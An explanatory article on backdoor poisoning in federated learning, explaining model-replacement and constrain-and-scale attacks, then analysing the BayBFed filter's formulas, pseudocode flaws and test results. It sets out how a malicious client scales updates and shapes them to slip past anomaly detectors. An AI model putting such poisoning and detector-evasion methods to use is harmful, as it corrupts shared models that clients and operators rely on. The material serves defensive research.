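# Filtering and Repairing Backdoored Models in Federated Learning: Bayesian Filters, GAN-Based Repair and the Need for Clean Data

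## How a federated model is poisoned and where the server can act

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Phones can train a shared word predictor without uploading what their owners type, and hospitals can train a shared cancer classifier without exchanging patient records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, and combines what they send into one shared model, the global model.

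The server never sees the clients' training data, which protects privacy but also lets a client train on anything without the server noticing. A malicious client can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to an input pattern that the attacker chooses. The server can try to keep the backdoor out by rejecting suspicious contributions, or try to remove it from the model afterwards.

### One round of federated averaging

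The standard algorithm is federated averaging, and it proceeds in rounds. In round $t$:

1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (the weights) written $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$, trains on its own $n_k$ examples, and arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The clients send their new weights to the server.
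4. The server averages them, and a client with more examples counts for more.

With $n$ for the number of examples that the chosen clients hold together, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

The fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the same step also has the form

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\bigr).$$

In some systems clients send the new weights, and in others they send the difference from $w_t$. "Client update" here means either one. In the second formula, each round adds to the previous model rather than starting afresh.

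Clients' datasets usually differ in distribution, because one person's photos or messages do not represent everyone's. Such data are called non-IID, meaning not "independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They sorted 60,000 images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks, and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients held only two different digits. Averaging still worked, but slowly. With the same training settings, a network that reached 99% test accuracy after 20 rounds on shuffled data needed 229 rounds on the sorted data. Such differences make defense harder, because an honest client with only 1s and 7s sends a very different update from an honest client with only 3s and 8s.

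### How one client plants a backdoor

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) defines a backdoor by a target label and a set of inputs the attacker chooses. The backdoored model gives the target label to every input in the set and behaves normally on all others. The trigger is the feature that puts an input in the set. In *BadNets* (2017), the trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

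A trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally in the input, so nobody has to tamper with the input to set off the backdoor. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, and a word predictor to finish certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice.

To train the backdoor, the malicious client mixes triggered examples carrying the attacker's label with ordinary, correctly labelled ones. For the striped cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images into each batch of 64. The client's model then learns both the backdoor and the main task, but the backdoor still has to survive the averaging step.

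Suppose that ten clients hold equally many examples, so that each update counts for a tenth. Follow a single weight. Its value is 0.50 in the current global model and 0.80 in the attacker's backdoored version. Suppose also that the nine honest changes to this weight cancel out, which is roughly what happens late in training. If the attacker sends 0.80, the new global value is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.50 + 0.80}{10} = 0.53,$$

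a tenth of the change that the attacker wanted. But nothing obliges the attacker to send 0.80. It can send the old value plus ten times the desired change, $0.50 + 10 \times 0.30 = 3.50$, and then

$$\frac{9 \times 0.50 + 3.50}{10} = 0.80.$$

An attacker who does this for every weight replaces the global model with its own, an attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement. The attacker sends $w_t + \gamma(X - w_t)$, where $X$ is the backdoored model and the factor $\gamma$ offsets the share that one update gets in the average. In their experiments that share was a hundredth, so $\gamma$ was 100. A single malicious client in a single round immediately raised the model's success on the backdoor task to almost 100%. Success then declined gradually, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. Training on poisoned data without scaling up the update failed in the same single-round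 test.

It is unclear how often an attacker could do this in a real system. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as less realistic than slow poisoning, in which malicious clients send backdoored updates over many rounds. Slow poisoning can work without enlarged updates. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, sampling ten per round. The malicious clients sent poisoned updates without enlarging them. After 200 rounds, the model gave the attacker's label to 51.5% of triggered images with one malicious client and 87.0% with four.

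An enlarged update is also conspicuous, and attackers have an answer to that too. In the constrain-and-scale attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the malicious client minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}} .$$

The first term is the combined error on ordinary and triggered examples. The second penalizes whatever the server's detector measures, such as distance from the global model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the detector. Non-IID data make the malicious update harder to detect because honest updates already vary widely.

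### Four measures

The attacker wants the model to score high on two measures. The backdoor success rate, which papers abbreviate as BA (backdoor accuracy) or ASR (attack success rate), is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Lian and colleagues compute the backdoor success rate only on inputs that do not already belong to the target class. Otherwise, if the target were "bird" and a tenth of the test images showed birds, a model with no backdoor that still recognised them would score about 10%. A more basic limit is that only someone who knows the trigger can compute the rate. Researchers know the trigger because they planted it, but Andreina and colleagues point out that the defender of a live system does not.

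The other two measures describe a filter, and here "positive" means malicious. Kumari, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *BayBFed*, define the true positive rate as the share of malicious updates that the filter rejects, and the true negative rate as the share of honest updates that it accepts. Take an invented case with 30 updates, six of them malicious:

| | Filter rejects | Filter accepts | Total |
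|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Honest updates | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 8 | 22 | 30 |

The true positive rate is 5/6, or 83%, and the true negative rate is 21/24, or 87.5%. The overall share of correct decisions would be a poor substitute for these two rates, because a filter that accepted every update would be right about 24 of the 30 and stop no attacks.

The three rejected honest clients matter as well as the malicious row. *FedSurrogate* (2026) warns that wrongly flagging a client whose data would have enriched the model can noticeably degrade it. With non-IID data, one of the three may be the only client that holds some class. Rejecting them also raises the weight of the malicious update that got through, from 1/25 to 1/22 if all updates count equally.

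Even together, the two rates do not determine what happens to the model. Lian and colleagues tested three filters against their four malicious clients on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to the others. FLAME clusters the updates, caps the size of each update and adds noise. FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server computes on a small clean dataset, and scales the client's update accordingly. The true positive rates below follow from the shares of malicious updates that each filter let in.

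| Filter | True positive rate | Backdoor success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.0% | 85.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 94.8% | 9.4% | 84.5% |
| FLAME | 78.2% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust | 36.5% | 20.6% | 86.5% |

FLTrust admitted almost two thirds of the malicious updates and FLAME only about a fifth, yet FLTrust ended with a weaker backdoor, probably because it shrinks much of what it admits. Judging a defence therefore requires all four numbers.

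### Filtering before aggregation

Filtering means rejecting or down-weighting suspect client updates before they enter the global model. This requires access to each update separately, which many federated systems deliberately prevent because an update can leak information about the client's training data. These systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result, so a filter has no individual updates to compare. Designers of filters also commonly assume that most clients are honest. Kumari and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients.

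Andreina and colleagues designed a defense that works with secure aggregation. A group of clients tests each new global model on private data and votes on whether to keep it. On two image datasets, the defense detected up to 100% of poisoned rounds, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. However, rejecting a round also discards all its honest updates.

Bayesian filters judge updates with the help of a prior and a posterior, and a coin shows what these are. Let $\theta$ be the coin's unknown chance of landing heads. Before any toss, an observer thinks that the coin is probably close to fair. That belief, written as a probability distribution over $\theta$, is the prior. The observer then tosses the coin ten times and gets eight heads. Bayes' rule combines the belief with the evidence:

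$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta).$$

The result is the posterior, which is easy to calculate if the prior is a Beta distribution. This distribution has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that act like counts of heads and tails already seen. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and updating the distribution only requires adding the new counts to $a$ and $b$. Starting from Beta(5, 5), eight heads and two tails give Beta(13, 7). The expected chance of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.65, still well below the 0.80 observed in the tosses. If ten more tosses also give eight heads, the first posterior serves as the new prior, and the result is Beta(21, 9), with a mean of 0.70.

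The same routine suits federated learning, where new evidence arrives every round. This is why BayBFed, the filter by Kumari and colleagues, builds on the Beta distribution. The firmer the prior, the less new evidence changes the estimate. An observer who had started from Beta(50, 50) would have moved only to 0.53 after the first ten tosses.

### Why a filter cannot undo earlier rounds

The second averaging formula starts from $w_t$. If $w_t$ already contains a backdoor, every honest client begins its training from a backdoored model, and a filter that makes no mistakes from then on gives the same result as honest training alone. *CRFL* (2021) therefore treats the global model as infected from the attack round onwards, even if the attackers behave honestly afterwards.

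Honest training weakens a backdoor, but slowly and unreliably. Lian and colleagues removed their four malicious clients and ran 100 purely honest rounds. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate fell from 87.0% to 53.2% in one network and from 81.1% to 60.8% in another. In a simple network trained on MNIST, it fell only from 99.3% to 97.5%. Some attacks are designed to last. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents one that optimises its trigger during training. Its malicious clients left after 400 rounds, and the backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds afterwards.

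When no honest client holds a triggered input, honest training never directly corrects the model's mistake, which probably explains why the backdoor persists. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noticed that their green-car backdoor faded sooner than one based on striped walls behind the car, and suggested that this was because green cars resemble data honest clients already have. The effect is clearer in their word predictor. Word representations made up 94% of its weights, and a client changes only those for words in its own data, so honest training barely affects a rare trigger sentence.

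Timing also matters because, according to Andreina and colleagues, the model changes so fast very early in training that a backdoor can vanish within a round. A server may therefore lose little by waiting until after those first rounds to switch on its filter. But if it switches the filter on late, or the filter misses a few poisoned updates once the model is mature, further filtering will not remove the backdoor.

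### Repair afterwards

Repair means changing a model that already contains a backdoor so that the trigger stops working. It acts on the global model and does not need access to individual clients' updates, so it works with secure aggregation. Repair needs inputs to expose the backdoor and to preserve the model's performance on its normal task while the weights change. These are usually clean data, meaning examples that the server holds and knows to be free of poisoning, and most methods need them labelled.

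Lian and colleagues tried this with 100 clean labelled images. Training the CIFAR-10 model further on them left the backdoor's success rate at 86.0%. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, reduced the rate from 87.0% to 20.9%, but main-task accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Some accuracy loss is hard to avoid. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) attribute it to entanglement, meaning that the neurons that respond to the trigger often encode useful features as well, so removing them to weaken the backdoor also damages those features.

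Several repairs generate some of the inputs they need with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea, which sets two neural networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data. The inventors compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on one objective:

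$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator classifies real samples as real, and the second is high when it classifies generated samples as fake. The discriminator is trained to raise the sum of the two terms. The generator affects only the second term and is trained to lower it by producing samples that the discriminator classifies as real. In practice, training alternates between one or more discriminator steps and one generator step.

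For a fixed generator whose samples follow the distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)} .$$

If the generator matches the real data exactly, the best possible discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample, which is no better than guessing. Real training often stops short of that point. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too far ahead of its discriminator can collapse and turn many different noise inputs into the same sample. A repair that relied on such a generator would have only a narrow range of the inputs it needs. The training objective also requires real examples, because its first term averages over them, and a federated server normally has none of its clients' data.

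## Scoring and rejecting client updates with BayBFed

BayBFed is a filter that scores every client update, rejects those whose scores stand out, and averages the rest. Kumari and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. The server needs no clean data, labeled or unlabeled, but it must see each client's weights, so BayBFed does not work with secure aggregation.

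BayBFed scores each client update using two calculations. One uses the Beta and Bernoulli processes from Bayesian statistics to keep a statistical summary of each client's weights, which it revises whenever that client takes part. The other uses a variant of the Chinese restaurant process to sort the updates into groups and measure how badly each update fits them.

### Why a distribution and not a distance

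Most earlier filters worked on the raw weights, measuring an update's distance from the global model, its direction, or its closeness to other updates. Kumari and colleagues object that such measures work only under conditions the server does not control. By their account, the filters Krum and Auror require honest clients to have similar data, while FoolsGold requires honest clients' data to differ and malicious clients' data to be alike. An attacker who knows what the filter measures can also keep its update within the range of honest updates, as the constrain-and-scale attack does.

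BayBFed instead describes each client's weights by a probability distribution and compares distributions. Any training strategy produces a set of weights, so a distribution over those weights should reflect every adjustment the client made. An attacker can limit the distance or angle between its model and the global model, but it must still move some weights towards the backdoor for the trigger to work.

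Kumari and colleagues present this as an intuition before they turn to experiments. A distribution calculated from the weights cannot contain information that the weights lack, but it can make a difference easier to detect. Because the server carries the distribution from round to round, it can also reflect what the same client sent before. BayBFed's score still uses distance, along with angle.

### Beta and Bernoulli processes

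In the earlier example, a Beta distribution described the observer's belief about one coin's unknown chance of landing heads. A Beta process does the same for an unlimited collection of coins, each with its own chance of heads. A Bernoulli process models tossing every coin once and recording which land heads.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) uses the pair to describe objects by their features. Each coin stands for one feature, and heads means that the object has it. For text, each coin could stand for a word, and each document would be one round of tosses, with heads for the words that occur in it.

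In symbols, a Beta process has two parameters. The base measure $H$ is the prior guess about the chances, and the concentration $c$ expresses how firm that guess is:

$$A \sim \mathrm{BP}(c, H), \qquad X \mid A \sim \mathrm{BeP}(A).$$

$A$ is the whole collection of chances, and $X$ is one round of tosses. If $H$ lists separate coins with prior guesses $q_j$, then coin $j$ has a chance of heads $p_j$ that follows an ordinary Beta distribution:

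$$p_j \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(c\,q_j,\; c\,(1-q_j)\bigr).$$

The earlier prior, Beta(5, 5), corresponds to $c = 10$ and $q = 0.5$, so the concentration $c$ acts like a number of tosses already seen. The chances of different coins need not add up to one. BayBFed states in its appendix that they do, but that is a property of the Dirichlet process, a relative of the Beta process.

*Combinatorial clustering and the beta negative binomial process* (2011) proves that the two processes are conjugate. This means that when the prior is a Beta process and the data come from a Bernoulli process, the posterior is again a Beta process, and only its parameters change. Yue (2007), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, gives the new parameters after $n$ rounds of tosses $X_1, \dots, X_n$:

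$$A \mid X_1,\dots,X_n \sim \mathrm{BP}\left(c+n,\; \frac{c}{c+n}H + \frac{1}{c+n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right).$$

This is the same rule as before, as the coin example shows. With $c = 10$, a prior guess of 0.5 and eight heads in ten tosses, the new concentration is 20 and the new guess is $\frac{10}{20}\times 0.5 + \frac{8}{20} = 0.65$, which is the mean of Beta(13, 7).

A hierarchical Beta process adds a level to the Beta process. *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process* (Thibaux and Jordan, 2007) introduced it and applied it to sorting documents into categories. One Beta process describes how common each word is overall. Each category, such as sport or politics, then has its own Beta process with the overall one as its base measure, so word frequencies can vary between categories while staying tied to the overall frequencies.

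BayBFed puts clients in the place of categories. One baseline process, $A \sim \mathrm{BP}(c,H)$, describes the global model before training, and each client $i$ has its own process around it:

$$A_i \sim \mathrm{BP}(c_i, A), \qquad W_i \mid A_i \sim \mathrm{BeP}(A_i).$$

$W_i$ stands for the weights that client $i$ sends. These are the complete new weights and not their difference from the global model.

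### The summary of each client's weights

To set up the summary, the server puts all the weights of the initial global model in one list. The base measure $H$ is a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that list. Kumari and colleagues set the baseline concentration to 5. Each client chosen in the first round starts with the same $H$ and a concentration $c_i$ drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 5. A draw of zero, which has a probability of about 0.7%, would make the next formula divide by zero, so code should exclude it. Clients that first take part in a later round presumably start in the same way.

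When client $i$ sends its weights $W_{i,1},\dots,W_{i,l}$, where $l$ is the number of weights in the model, the server calculates the posterior:

$$A_i \mid W_i \sim \mathrm{BP}\left(c_i + l,\; \frac{c_i}{c_i+l}\,H_i + \frac{1}{c_i\, l}\sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{i,k}\right).$$

The new concentration and base measure serve as the client's prior the next time it takes part. Because of conjugacy, the server can compute them using only additions and multiplications, without computationally intensive integration.

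The formula departs from the textbook version by using a neural network's weights, which are numbers such as 0.37 or −0.02, in place of the zeros and ones that a Bernoulli process produces. The proof of conjugacy does not cover such values, so $H_i$ is better read as a running summary of the client's weights than as a probability.

The other departure is the factor in front of the sum. Yue's formula has $1/(c+n)$, but BayBFed multiplies the two terms in the denominator instead of adding them, giving $1/(c_i l)$. Applied to the coin, BayBFed's factor gives $0.25 + \frac{8}{10 \times 10} = 0.33$, so eight heads in ten tosses would lower the estimated chance of heads from 0.50 to 0.33. The product is probably not a single misprint, because it appears everywhere Kumari and colleagues state the formula.

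The choice of factor matters when implementing BayBFed. Suppose a model has a million weights and a client's concentration starts at $c_i = 5$. In the first round, BayBFed's formula divides the average of the client's weights by 5 before it enters $H_i$. The concentration then rises to 1,000,005, so in the second round the average is divided by about a million. With the textbook factor, the second update would count for about half of the new summary. If the formula is followed literally, any update after a client's first has almost no effect on $H_i$, and the memory that could distinguish BayBFed from a one-round distance does very little.

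### The Chinese restaurant process

The server does not know in advance how many groups the updates will form. Updates from honest clients with non-IID data may form several, and malicious clients may add one or more. Many clustering methods require this number as an input, but the Chinese restaurant process lets it grow with the data.

Its name comes from a picture that Gershman and Blei trace to the seemingly endless seating of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. Customers enter one at a time, and there is no limit to the number of tables. The first customer sits at the first table. Each later customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or opens a new table with a probability proportional to a fixed number $\alpha$. For customer $n$, and a table $k$ with $n_k$ people,

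$$P(\text{table } k) = \frac{n_k}{n-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}.$$

*A tutorial on Dirichlet process mixture modeling* (Li, Schofield and Gönen, 2019) gives an example with ten customers, three at one table and seven at another. With $\alpha = 1$, the eleventh customer joins the smaller table with probability 3/11, joins the larger one with probability 7/11, and opens a new table with probability 1/11. Customers are more likely to join larger tables, and a larger $\alpha$ produces more tables.

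So far the seating ignores who the customers are. To group data, each table also has a mean and a spread, and the probability takes into account how well the newcomer fits. Write $f_k(y)$ for the height of table $k$'s normal curve at the newcomer's value $y$, and $f_0(y)$ for the height of a broad curve that describes tables not yet opened. Then

$$P(\text{table } k) \propto n_k\, f_k(y), \qquad P(\text{new table}) \propto \alpha\, f_0(y).$$

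Suppose the eleventh customer fits the small table well ($f = 0.40$), the large table badly ($f = 0.02$) and a new table slightly better than the large one ($f = 0.05$). The products are 1.20, 0.14 and 0.05. The customer now joins the small table with a probability of 86%, although the large table has more than twice as many people.

In BayBFed, the customers are client updates and the tables are clusters of updates. Kumari and colleagues call their variant CRP-Jensen because it replaces the curve heights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It also does not use $\alpha$ or the preference for large tables when choosing a cluster. It keeps only the open-ended number of clusters and the way a cluster's mean and spread change when an update joins.

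### Exchangeability

A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint probability unchanged. Coin tosses are exchangeable because two heads followed by a tail is as probable as a tail followed by two heads. Daily temperatures are not, because each day resembles the one before.

Bayesian models of this kind depend on exchangeability because of a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. As Gershman and Blei explain it, the theorem lets us treat an exchangeable sequence as if someone first drew a distribution from a prior and then drew every item independently from it. BayBFed assumes this structure when it gives a client a process $A_i$ and then treats the client's weights as draws from that process. Kumari and colleagues therefore require exchangeability both among the weights inside one update and among the updates of different clients.

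BayBFed argues that the weights inside an update are exchangeable because the posterior formula uses only their sum, so their order cannot affect it. Their order indeed doesn't affect the calculation, but the weights are still not exchangeable, since a weight in the first layer of a network has a different role from one in the last. If a client swapped two weights, the network would behave differently while $H_i$ stayed the same. Only the distance and the angle to the global model can reflect such a swap, because they compare weights position by position.

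For different clients, they argue that each one trains without regard to the others, so the order in which updates reach the filter should not matter. In the Chinese restaurant process this is provable. Gershman and Blei multiply the seating probabilities of $N$ customers at $K$ tables, with $N_k$ people at table $k$, and get

$$P(\text{seating}) = \alpha^K \cdot \frac{(N_1-1)!\,(N_2-1)!\cdots(N_K-1)!}{\alpha\,(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+N-1)},$$

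which depends on the sizes of the tables and not on who came first. With $\alpha = 1$, take Ann and Bob at one table and Cem at another. If they arrive in that order, the probability is $1 \times \frac12 \times \frac13 = \frac16$. If Cem arrives first, followed by Ann and then Bob, the product is again $\frac16$.

The proof does not apply to BayBFed, which goes through the clients once and updates the clusters after each one, so early clients are compared with fewer clusters than later ones. The usual algorithm, which Li and colleagues set out line by line, makes many passes. In each pass, it removes every item from its cluster and reassigns it, partly because assignments can be unstable when only a few items have been assigned. Kumari and colleagues tested the effect of order by shuffling the updates on CIFAR-10, and the filter still kept the backdoor out.

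### Scoring one update

In each round, the server takes the chosen clients one at a time:

1. It measures the update's distance and angle from the current global model, shifts the weights by the cosine of the angle, and calculates a measurement error.
2. It revises the client's base measure and calculates the client's distribution $p$.
3. It calculates a distribution $q$ for every existing cluster and one for a new, empty cluster.
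4. It calculates the divergence between $p$ and each $q$. The largest value is the client's score.
5. It assigns the update to a cluster and recalculates that cluster's mean and spread.

The first update of the training run starts the first cluster. After processing the round's last client, the server filters the updates and averages those that remain. The pseudocode never resets the clusters, so they carry over to the next round. Because filtering comes last, malicious updates also join and alter clusters.

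Let $G$ be the current global model and $d_i$ the straight-line distance between $W_i$ and $G$. The server adds the same number to every weight and multiplies that number by the distance to get the measurement error $\sigma_i$:

$$W^{\text{up}}_{i,k} = W_{i,k} + \cos(W_i, G), \qquad \sigma_i = d_i \cdot \cos(W_i, G).$$

In the clustering model, measurement error is how far an observation may lie from its cluster's true center. Li and colleagues assume one known value for all observations, which they call crude but pragmatic, while BayBFed gives each client its own value. Kumari and colleagues found both formulas by experiment. They reason that an attacker can adjust the distance or the cosine separately, but that the relation between the two still differs for malicious and honest updates.

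BayBFed calls $\cos(W_i,G)$ the cosine angular distance, so it is not entirely clear whether the code should calculate the cosine or one minus the cosine, which is what "cosine distance" usually means. When two updates point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. An invented model with only two weights, $G = (0.3, 0.4)$, shows how much the choice matters. An honest client sends $(0.4, 0.3)$, and a malicious client multiplies the same change by ten and sends $(1.3, -0.6)$.

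| | Distance from $G$ | Cosine | Error, using the cosine | Error, using one minus the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| Enlarged update | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.12 |

The enlarged update gets the larger error in both cases, by a factor of about two in one and about two hundred in the other. The next formula fits the cosine itself better, because it uses the average of the shifted weights as the width of a normal curve, which has to be positive. A network's weights typically average close to zero, so adding a number near 1 gives a positive width, while adding a number near 0 might not.

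Write $\bar W_i$ for the average of the client's shifted weights, which is 1.31 for the honest update in the table, and $N(x; \mu, \sigma)$ for the height at $x$ of a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma$. With $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ taken from the initial global model, the client's distribution and that of cluster $k$ are

$$p_i = N\bigl(N(\bar W_i; \mu_G, \sigma_G) + H_i;\; 1,\; \bar W_i\bigr), \qquad q_k = N(\bar W_i; \mu_k, \sigma_k).$$

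The formula for $p_i$ nests one normal curve inside another. The inner curve measures how typical the client's average would be of the initial model. The server adds the base measure $H_i$, which incorporates the summary of the client's weights, and puts the sum into the outer curve, which has mean 1 and width $\bar W_i$. Kumari and colleagues give no derivation for this outer curve. The formula for $q_k$ measures how typical the same average would be of cluster $k$. For a new cluster, the curve has a preset mean $\mu_0$ and a variance equal to the client's measurement error plus a preset variance $\sigma_0^2$.

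The programmer has to decide how to turn $H_i$, which begins as a normal distribution, into the number or list of numbers needed here. The programmer also has to decide how to produce the whole distributions that the next step compares, because each formula gives only a single height when applied to a single average. The code presumably evaluates the curves at many points, since Kumari and colleagues treat $p$ as a list of values.

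### The divergence and the cluster update

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

This is zero if the two are identical. But it changes when $p$ and $q$ trade places, and it becomes infinite if $q$ is zero somewhere that $p$ is not. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = \frac12(p+q)$:

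$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

If one coin has an 80% chance of heads and another is fair, the average of their distributions gives heads a 65% chance. With base-2 logarithms, the two Kullback-Leibler terms are 0.078 and 0.068, so the divergence is 0.073. The divergence between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails is 1, the maximum.

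The scores that Kumari and colleagues plot far exceed that limit, reaching about 5 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on MNIST. The formula cannot give such values for proper probability distributions. Most likely, the code applies it to lists of curve heights that do not add up to one. The scores can still rank updates from less to more unusual, but they have no fixed scale, and normalising the lists first would change them.

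With three existing clusters, a client has four divergences, one for each cluster and one for a new cluster. BayBFed takes the largest:

$$s_i = \max_k \,\mathrm{JSD}(p_i \,\|\, q_k).$$

BayBFed uses the largest divergence, whereas a clustering method would normally use the smallest, which marks the best fit. Kumari and colleagues justify this choice with their experiments, in which the values in $p$ were at or very near zero for malicious updates and larger for honest ones. Malicious updates therefore lay farther from the clusters, and taking the maximum makes that difference clearer. It also means that an honest client that fits one cluster well and another badly is scored on the bad fit.

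The same maximum decides which cluster the update joins, and the intention is that malicious updates end up in a new one. The server then recalculates the mean and spread of the cluster that the update has joined. The formulas use precision, $\tau$, which is one divided by the variance, so a tight cluster has a high precision:

$$\mu_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{\bar W_i\, n_k \tau_k + \mu_0 \tau_0}{n_k \tau_k + \tau_0}, \qquad \sigma_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n_k \tau_k + \tau_0} + \sigma_i^2 .$$

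The new mean is a weighted average of the evidence and the preset mean $\mu_0$, whose precision is $\tau_0$. The preset mean counts less as the cluster gains updates and becomes tighter. For example, if $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\tau_0 = 1$, and the honest update from the table (average 1.31, error 0.14) joins a cluster with $n_k = 3$ and $\tau_k = 4$, the new mean is $1.31 \times 12/13 = 1.21$. The new spread is $1/13 + 0.14^2$, or about 0.10.

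Li and colleagues derive nearly the same formulas, but they use the average of all the cluster's members where BayBFed uses the newest client's average. Taken literally, BayBFed's version treats every earlier member as if it had sent the same update as the newest one, so the cluster's mean follows whichever client joined last. The second formula gives a variance in Li and colleagues' derivation, but BayBFed labels it a standard deviation. Code that follows that label will make the clusters too narrow or too wide.

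### The two filtering rules

Once every client in the round has a score, the server decides which updates to keep. It uses two rules, each based on a pattern that Kumari and colleagues saw in the scores of malicious updates.

In one pattern, malicious updates scored much higher than honest ones, and the honest scores all lay below the average of the round. The server therefore keeps an update only if its score is below the mean:

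$$s_i < \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j .$$

Suppose five clients score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 4.0. The mean is 1.02, so the server rejects the last update, the only one above the mean, and keeps the other four. The threshold needs no tuning, because the malicious score itself pulls the mean far above the honest scores. But scores can never all lie below their mean, so the rule rejects at least one update in every round, even when no client is malicious.

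In the other pattern, the malicious updates had nearly the same score. This happened with network traffic from smart-home devices, where the malicious scores were equal and differed from the honest ones. The second rule therefore rejects an update if its score already appears among those of the other clients. Two scores calculated from millions of weights will rarely match exactly, so code would need a tolerance for treating them as equal, which Kumari and colleagues do not specify.

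The pseudocode does not implement this rule as the text describes it. It keeps an update if the update's score is not in the list of stored scores, but by then the list contains every client's score, so the condition is never true and only the mean rule has any effect. Comparing each score only with those of the other clients would fix this, but the pseudocode tests the two rules separately, so it would still keep an update that passes one rule even if it fails the other.

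The outcome can depend on how the rules are combined. For example, if three malicious updates each score 0.08 and three honest ones score 0.02, 0.11 and 0.13, the mean of all six scores is 0.083.

| Rule for keeping an update | Malicious updates kept | Honest updates kept |
|---|---|---|
| Score below the mean | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Score shared with no other client | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Both conditions | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
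| Either condition | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Requiring both conditions is the safest reading because it keeps out malicious updates of either pattern, but here it also discards two honest clients. Using only the rule that suits the pattern would sort every client correctly, but the server has no labels with which to identify the pattern.

The server averages the remaining updates and sends the result to the clients as the next global model. Unlike ordinary federated averaging, BayBFed gives every accepted update equal weight, regardless of how many examples the client reports, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating that number. In the example with five clients, each of the four accepted updates has a weight of one quarter.

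## What BayBFed's tests show and leave open

Kumari and colleagues tested BayBFed in 2023 on five datasets. Three contain small images: CIFAR-10, MNIST (digits) and FMNIST (clothing). The fourth contains Reddit posts from November 2017. Each author counts as a client, and the model learns to predict the next word. The fifth contains network traffic from smart-home and office devices, and the model learns to predict the next packet. Most image and word runs had 30 clients per round, and the traffic runs had 60 or 100. Between 20% and 50% of the clients were malicious. The filter assumes that most clients are honest, which is not the case at 50%.

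### Results against two attacks

The main attack was constrain-and-scale, in which a malicious client trains its update to look normal and then enlarges it. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, BayBFed | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, BayBFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 92.2 |
| Reddit | 100.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
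| Network traffic | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | 43.0 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
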